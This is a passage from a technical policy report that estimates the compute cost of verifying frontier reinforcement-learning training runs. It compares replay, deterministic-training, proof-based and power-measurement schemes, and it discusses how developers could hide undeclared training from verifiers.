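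Recording slows the provider's training whether or not anyone checks a block. It added 11–28% to ordinary training time for Qwen3-14B and 18–36% for Llama-3.1-8B, with the largest blocks adding the least. Replay takes additional time. Baseline training of Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples took 114.9 seconds, while replaying just one of the largest blocks, covering four layers for 16 steps, took 122.1 seconds because the protected environment ran on an ordinary processor.

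The customer chooses the sampling rate. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks gives an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the provider changed only a tenth of the parameters in one step, checking half the blocks gives a 50% chance of detecting the change.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a provider could alter a model's output while staying within the rounding tolerance. In 16-bit arithmetic, the change in activations needed was often no larger than ordinary rounding error, but in 32-bit arithmetic it was much larger. They consider the attack difficult for a service that must answer customers quickly, since the provider would have to solve an optimisation problem for each request. A developer generating rollouts for its own training has no such deadline, and INTELLECT-2's contributors generated their rollouts in 16-bit arithmetic.

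### Running everything twice

Some earlier designs replay the whole run and require identical results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), an auditor repeats all of the training that a client paid for. If the final weights differ, the auditor and the trainer compare hashes of earlier checkpoints to find where the two runs first differ.

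To get identical results from different types of GPU, the trainer and auditor both calculate in higher precision than the final model needs and round after each operation. The trainer records which way it rounded when the choice was close, and the auditor follows those choices. The results matched across three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2–1.4 times as long as in normal training, and the auditor took 1.3–1.7 times as long. The verification overhead was therefore 130–170% of the ordinary run, on top of the trainer's 20–40% slowdown.

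In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), two or more providers do the same job. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. The referee can identify the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

Verde uses kernels that add numbers in a fixed order on any GPU. These slowed training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on an A100, and adapter training of an 8-billion-parameter model by 126%. If two providers each run the training 67% slower, together they use 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run. To settle a dispute, each provider has to repeat less than 6% of the run if it saves 20 checkpoints and then 20 more within each disputed interval.

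The measurements used 32-bit arithmetic on single GPUs, whereas frontier training uses lower precision and thousands of chips. A verifier could still use the dispute procedure for spot checks. If the prover and verifier disagreed about a sampled step, a judge could recompute one operation instead of the whole step, provided that their systems gave identical results when both were honest.

### Cryptographic proofs

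A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a computation correctly without giving the verifier access to the data or weights, but producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof time of 22 minutes for a single training step on 16 images with a 10-million-parameter image classifier. Their own replay method took 6 seconds for the same task.

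*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) lists only one system that has proved training steps for a model with billions of parameters. It took about 250 seconds to prove each step of adapter training on a 13-billion-parameter model. The paper notes that such systems first convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. It also cites Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

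A verification scheme proposed in June 2026 is designed to add only 2–10% to the developer's cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor would then choose steps, and the developer would rerun them and prove that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct. Independent devices would record the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened.

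The 2–10% overhead is an estimate that nobody has demonstrated. Most of it comes from making training deterministic, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% in a test on eight H100s. Hashing is expected to add another 0.5–1.5% once the software is optimised. The current software adds 1.6–3.3%, which would bring the total to about 3–12%. The estimate also leaves out the overhead of generating the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is about 36 months away. Their design covers only the pretraining of dense models, and they list reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models among 13 open problems.

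### Which figures carry over to a frontier run

The table gives the cost that each design reports and what it is measured against.

| System | Task and model | Untrusted party | What the checker re-executes | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | Contributors of rollouts | Prefill for a random subset; share not given | About 1% of generation speed for fingerprints; checking cost not given |
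| grail-v0, Templar Research | Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion | Contributors of rollouts | Prefill and rewards for a random subset; share not given | Not given |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, 25 million trained parameters in a 4-billion model | Hired trainer | 5% of steps, by a committee of five | 14.3% of the unverified run's computing, modelled |
| AFTune, Jin and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, 8 and 14 billion | Cloud company | Blocks of layers and steps; customer sets the rate | 11–36% of training time for recording; replay is extra |
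| Verde, Arun and colleagues | Training, 1 billion; adapter training, 8 billion | All but one of the hired trainers | The whole run, by a second trainer | 67–126% of normal training time for each run, plus the second run |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training on fixed data, 23 and 117 million | Hired trainer | The whole run | 130–170% of normal training time for the auditor; 20–40% for the trainer |
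| Proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Dense pretraining, 405 billion; not built | Developer | Random parts of sampled steps, by proof | 2–10% of training cost, estimated; proofs are extra |

The overhead of making fingerprints is the easiest figure to apply to the example run, because it comes from a live reinforcement-learning run and the size of a TOPLOC fingerprint doesn't grow with the model. Slowing generation by 1% would add about 0.7% to the example run's chip time, since generation takes 70% of it. The developer would incur this overhead for the whole run, however few rollouts the verifier checked.

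The measured slowdown from deterministic training is a less certain guide. If determinism slowed the update by the measured 1.6–8.2%, the example run would take 0.4–2.1% more chip time, but the measurement used one way of dividing a dense model across eight chips. Large models often need a method that splits each layer across chips, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth for that method by 64–89%.

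OVIG's 14.3% overhead depends on its committee size, audit rate and very short training steps, so it is not a usable estimate for a frontier run.

AFTune's recording would be hard to scale to long rollouts. Dividing Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers into groups of four gives nine boundaries, counting the input and output. Each token needs 8,192 bytes at each boundary for activations and the same for gradients, so the 131 million tokens in one step of the example run would need about 19 TB of storage. The whole run would need 19 PB, more than the full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model.

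The slowdowns reported by Verde and by Srivastava and colleagues were measured with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic on single GPUs, so they are a poor guide to slowdowns in current large-scale training. Their requirement for a second full run also applies at large scale, and it would add at least 100% of the original run's compute however fast the kernels became.

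## The verification bill for a frontier-scale run

A verifier needs about 7–26% of the example run's chip time for a 95% chance of catching violations that occur in 1% of its steps, depending on how it checks the rollouts. It needs only 1–2% if the goal is to reliably catch wrong updates that make up at least a tenth of the run. For a frontier-scale run, the stricter check costs tens of millions of dollars and the looser one costs a few million.

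### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning

*How well does RL scale* estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost of training the first reasoning models. Developers have since expanded it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, attribute the major capability gains of late 2025 to more computing for reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more computing for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand claim from a marketing blog.

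The most detailed accounts come from open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) breaks down the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final reinforcement-learning runs took 115,142 GPU-hours, or 7.8% of the 1.49 million used for all final training runs. Generation took 69% of the reinforcement-learning hours, close to the 70% assumed for the example run.

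Other projects report very different shares, partly because many of them start from a model that someone else pretrained. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), reinforcement learning took 1.4% of the recorded GPU-hours. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning took five times as many GPU-hours as all the other training stages combined.

Run lengths vary even more. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model for 8,000 steps, while the released Indic model had 40. These counts aren't fully comparable, because different developers define a step differently. The 80 steps in *QUEST* (2026), which trained a research agent, contained 320 updates. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes one of the larger open runs, which trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to write mathematical proofs. That model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion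 of them active, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Run | Length or batch size | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 40 steps | 763 GPU-hours |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30-billion-parameter model, second stage | 300 steps | 1,223 GPU-hours |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reasoning run | 8,000 steps | About 11,300 GPU-hours |
| *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Olmo 3 | Several final runs | 115,142 GPU-hours |
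| Example run | 1,000 steps of 8,192 rollouts | 218,000 chip-hours |
| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | 2,048 rollouts per step, up to 131,072 tokens each | 1,088 GPUs |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Over 100 million rollouts | Up to 7.1 million GPU-hours |

The Beam figure is an upper limit, calculated as if Reflection had used its full capacity of 10,496 GPUs for all four weeks.

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the chip-hours, steps or rollouts in their reinforcement-learning runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of released models, but they don't separate reinforcement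 learning from the rest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

Longer tasks alone could make frontier runs much larger than the example run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that training on tasks at the limit of current abilities could require over a million output tokens per attempt. At a million tokens per attempt, the example run would take about 14 million chip-hours, not counting the extra attention computation.

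The frontier estimates below therefore assume a run on 100,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That is 100 million chip-hours, 14 times the upper limit for Beam. They also assume that the run has 1,000 steps and divides its chip time the same way as the example run.

### Four plans for the example run

The simplest plan is to replay 258 random steps in full, which takes 25.8% as much chip time as the run itself. If the verifier checks rollouts with prefill instead of regenerating them, each step takes 0.475 of the time of a full replay, and the total falls to 12.3%. If one pass can serve both the rollout check and the update, each step takes 0.30 of the time of a full replay, and the total is 7.7%.

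The fourth plan separates the two kinds of check. The verifier examines 300 rollouts, including their environments and rewards, in each of 258 steps. This costs only 0.2% of the run, because 300 rollouts are less than 4% of a step. The verifier also checks 30 whole steps by using prefill and replaying the updates, which costs another 1.4%.

| Plan | Share of the run's chip time | What it detects |
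|---|---|---|
| Full replay of 258 steps | 25.8% | Violations in 1% of steps, 95% of the time |
| 258 steps with prefill checks | 12.3% | The same |
| 258 steps with one shared pass | 7.7% | The same, if the shared pass works |
| 300 rollouts in each of 258 steps, plus 30 whole steps | 1.6% | Bad rollouts: 94%, if 1% of steps are bad and 1% of the rollouts in each. Wrong updates: 96% if 10% are wrong, 26% if 1% are |

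These probabilities assume that checking a bad step or rollout always exposes it, and the costs assume that the verifier's chips work as efficiently as the prover's.

The fourth plan is cheap mainly because it does much less to detect wrong updates. If a developer trained on undeclared, unrecorded examples in ten of the 1,000 steps, this plan would miss it about three times in four.

A verifier can improve on these plans by sampling rollouts in every step it checks, since the second and third plans check all 8,192 but gain little from those beyond the first 300. Replaying the updates of all 258 steps and checking 300 rollouts in each would cost 6.5% + 0.2% = 6.7%. This is cheaper than the plan with a shared pass and doesn't depend on the strict conditions that such a pass requires. The chance of catching the small rollout violations in the table would drop from 95% to 94%, and the chance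 of catching violations confined to a handful of rollouts would drop more.

The same change also reduces the fourth plan's total from 1.6% to just under 1%, because replaying 30 updates without examining every rollout in those steps takes 0.75%.

### Chip-hours and dollars

Denain and Wu assume that one GPU-hour costs $1.50–3.00. The table applies their prices to the Olmo 3 final runs and the hypothetical frontier run. The Olmo 3 figures are based on the assumptions that each run had 1,000 steps, that it split chip time in the same proportions as the example run, and that the verifier sampled each run separately.

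| | Olmo 3: GPU-hours | Olmo 3: cost | Frontier run: chip-hours | Frontier run: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training itself | 115,000 | $173,000–345,000 | 100 million | $150–300 million |
| Full replay | 29,700 | $45,000–89,000 | 25.8 million | $39–77 million |
| Prefill checks | 14,100 | $21,000–42,000 | 12.3 million | $18–37 million |
| Shared pass | 8,900 | $13,000–27,000 | 7.7 million | $12–23 million |
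| Sampled rollouts and 30 steps | 1,900 | $3,000–6,000 | 1.6 million | $2.5–4.9 million |

The dollar figures are more reliable for Olmo 3 because its GPU-hours are recorded, whereas estimates that start from FLOP depend heavily on utilisation. Denain and Wu use 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The example run averages about 13% over the whole step. At 1%, it would take 2.9 million chip-hours instead of 218,000, and verification would cost 13 times as much if the verifier were equally inefficient.

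Calculations built from component timings also tend to omit some of the work. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) estimates the cost of a step with 2,048 rollouts from single-GPU measurements. It leaves out communication between chips, weight transfers, reward scoring, and checkpoint reads and writes, and it treats the result as a lower bound. The example run allows for reward scoring but not for transferring new weights to the generating chips.

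Verification takes more compute if the verifier has to check more than the final run. Developing Olmo 3 took another 1.3 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, 11 times as many as the final runs. Shavit would require transcripts for all the training runs on inspected chips, because the verifier can't otherwise tell whether a piece of a model came from a small experiment or a large run. Applying prefill checks to all of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning at the same rate would take 173,000 GPU-hours, more than the final runs took.

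A released model can also come from several final runs. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI used reinforcement learning to train specialists in different subjects, then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from how the specialists score its outputs. Suppose there were ten specialists, each trained for 1,000 steps. If 1% of all 10,000 steps were bad, a verifier would need about 294 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. To have the same chance of catching ten bad steps within any one specialist's run, it would have to check about 26% of the steps in every run.

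### Storage, loading and the trusted cluster

If the model has a trillion parameters, keeping a full checkpoint for each of 1,000 steps takes 14 PB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, that costs $280,000 a month. The frontier developer could easily afford this, but the example run itself costs only $330,000–660,000 at the same chip prices. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the larger Olmo 3, the checkpoints would take about 0.45 PB and cost $9,000 a month.

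Keeping a full checkpoint only every ten steps, with small files of changed weights in between, cuts storage by about 90%, but the verifier has to replay all the updates in the interval around each sampled step. A random sample of 258 steps would fall in about 95 of the 100 intervals, so the verifier would replay nearly every update in the run. The plan with prefill checks would rise from 12.3% of the run's cost to about 30%. The fourth plan samples only 30 whole steps, which fall in about 26 intervals, but it would still rise from 1.6% to 7.5%.

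Which choice is cheaper depends on the size of the run. With the fourth plan, keeping fewer checkpoints would add $19,000–38,000 in computing costs for the example run and save about $250,000 a month on storage. For the frontier run, it would save the same amount on storage but add $9–18 million in computing costs. A frontier developer should therefore store every checkpoint, at least until the verifier has drawn its sample.

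Loading weights matters most when the verifier checks only a few rollouts in a step. In the example run, checking 300 rollouts takes about 1.8 chip-hours. Loading 2 TB of weights onto 1,024 chips, at the speed IBM achieved in the MLCommons benchmark, wastes another 0.9 chip-hours. The verifier may also need more than one set of weights per step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which rollouts in progress switched to new weights whenever an update finished, and the sampled tokens were on average five policy versions behind the trainer. The median rollout took 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. A verifier that loaded five versions for each step would spend more chip time loading than checking. It could avoid most of that loading by working through the sampled steps in order and applying the small files of changed weights to the model already in memory.

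The largest practical problem for a frontier run is the size of the trusted cluster. On 1,024 chips, replaying a single step of the frontier run would take about four days, and replaying 258 would take almost three years. To finish in 30 days, the verifier would need the following numbers of chips:

| Plan | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Full replay | 35,800 |
| Prefill checks | 17,000 |
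| Shared pass | 10,800 |
| Sampled rollouts and 30 steps | 2,300 |

Baker and colleagues list building even small trusted clusters among the open challenges for verification. A cluster also costs money when idle. At $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, 2,300 chips cost $30–60 million a year, but one 30-day check uses only $2.5–5 million of that. The dollar figures for the four plans therefore assume that the verifier shares the cluster among many developers or finds other work for it.

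Shavit suggests that the trusted cluster could be smaller if the prover did more of the computation. The verifier could ask for further intermediate results from part of the run, which the prover would recompute in its own data centre, and the cluster would only have to check them. This would work only if the results were hard to produce without an authentic transcript, and no one has yet shown how to guarantee that for reinforcement learning.

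### What changes the bill most

The next table varies one quantity at a time in the plan with prefill checks, which costs 12.3% under the standard assumptions.

| Quantity | Range | Share of the run's chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Generation's share of the step | 23% to 87% | 21% to 9% |
| Speed-up of prefill over generation | 3 to 8.4 times | 14% to 10% |
| Share of environments and rewards | 1% to 30% | 12% to 16% |
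| Steps in the run, with 1% of them bad | 100 to 8,000 | 45% to 1.7% |
| Smallest violation to detect, in a run of 1,000 steps | 0.1% to 10% of steps | 45% to 1.4% |

The range for generation comes from *CantoneseLLM v2*, where generation took 23% of the time in the first stage for a 30-billion-parameter model and 87% in the second. The calculation keeps environments and rewards at 5% and assigns the rest to the update. Generation's share can be low in agentic training too. In *SCALECUA* (2026), which trained models to use computers, only 16 of the 64 GPUs generated rollouts.

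Environments could take more than 30% of the chip time when they contain other models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes runs in which six of eight GPUs served a simulated user and two judges. If environments and rewards took 75% of the chip time and the verifier had to rerun all of them at full cost, the plan would cost 22%. Prefill checks on those models would make it much cheaper. The verifier also wouldn't have to copy the prover's reserved hardware, such as the 32 GPUs reserved for model judges throughout each reinforcement-learning stage in *Thomson* (2026).

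The size of the violation to be detected changes the cost by a factor of more than 30, while none of these technical quantities changes it by much more than a factor of two. Ignoring violations that affect fewer than 5% of steps would cut the cost from 12.3% to 2.7%, which saves a verifier far more than better kernels or faster prefill would.

The number of steps looks just as important only because the table keeps the share of bad steps constant. If the number of bad steps is instead fixed at ten, a verifier has to check about 26% of the run to catch them, whatever its length, and prefill checks again cost 12.3%. A regulator therefore has to decide how much forbidden training is dangerous before anyone can say what verification costs.

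### Comparison with acceptable costs

No one has established how much overhead developers or governments would tolerate. Shavit contrasts 1% with 20% only to illustrate an easy demand and a hard one. He also warns, citing the history of arms control, that the strictest possible verification can backfire by making parties less willing to comply. According to a 2026 design for a retrofitted monitoring system, acceptance will probably depend on keeping the system's cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%. That target covers both monitoring equipment and replay, so replay alone would have to cost less.

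Full replay exceeds even a 20% budget. Prefill checks on 258 steps fit within 20%, and replaying 258 updates with 300 sampled rollouts per step fits within 10%. Only the lower-compute version of the fourth plan, with 30 replayed updates, fits within 1%, and so narrowly that the extra 0.7% for making activation fingerprints would put it over the limit. Token-DiFR needs only the recorded seeds.

The overhead relative to all training also depends on how much of the computing goes to reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, prefill checks that use 12.3% as much computing as the reinforcement learning would add only 0.95% to the computing for all the final training runs, and full replay would add 2.0%. If reinforcement learning took half of all the computing for training, prefill checks would add 6.1%. Checking the pretraining as well would add little, since 299 checks in a million-step run use 0.03%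 of its computing.

Shavit recommends looking for cheap tests that can trigger more expensive ones. A verifier could use the 1% plan routinely and replay 258 steps only when it found something suspicious. This would keep the average cost low, but it wouldn't help catch violations that the routine plan missed. Random full inspections would help catch them. If one run in ten received the 6.7% check and the rest received the 1% check, the average cost would be about 1.5%. A developer that falsified ten updates would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of being caught, compared with about one in four under the routine plan alone.

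### Undeclared computing

All these plans test only work the developer has declared. A developer could submit an accurate transcript of one run while carrying out a forbidden run on other chips, or on the same chips at other times. To rule this out, the verifier needs compute accounting, which Baker and colleagues describe as measuring how much computing took place and checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

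One way to do this is to count the hours during which chips were active and estimate how many of them the declared work required:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

Baker and colleagues recommend using a high estimate of utilisation, so that the developer can't pass off hidden work as inefficiency. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, because honest runs are inefficient. The example run performs about 10²³ FLOP and uses 218,000 chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 40% utilisation, it would expect the run to take only 73,000 chip-hours, and two thirds of the chip-hours in an honest run would be unexplained.

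Replay can narrow this gap by measuring how long the declared work takes. The verifier has to regenerate some rollouts, because a prefill check skips the slow decoding that takes most of the time. Ten full replays would add 1% to the bill and provide ten measurements of the time and energy per step. The verifier would have to use the same kind of chips and similar batches, and still allow for stragglers.

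A developer could try to inflate the work it declares. For example, Baker and colleagues note that it could claim to have run the same job more times than it did, or submit code with pointless calculations that it never carried out. Checking for duplicates addresses the first, but detecting pointless calculations requires analysing the code, which they consider harder.

Power measurements offer another check, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the most hidden computing that a power reading leaves possible, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Measurements on A100 chips give a limit of 1.16 when the verifier knows only the power use and the number format of the declared work. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. The limit is loose because the energy per operation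 depends on things the developer controls, such as the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage.

If the verifier re-executes the declared work and measures its energy use, the limit falls to 0.34, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage at which the developer's chips ran. Without these settings, the limit stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of obtaining them is ready for use. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the developer's.

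A limit of 0.34 is still loose for reinforcement learning, because the example run uses only about 13% of its chips' peak capacity. A hidden workload of up to 34% could be larger than the declared one. Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and did not extend the limit to a whole data centre, where a developer could also choose how to spread the work. Power measurements could help expose a large secret run, but a few undeclared updates would use far too little energy to stand out. The verifier has to replay updates to find those.
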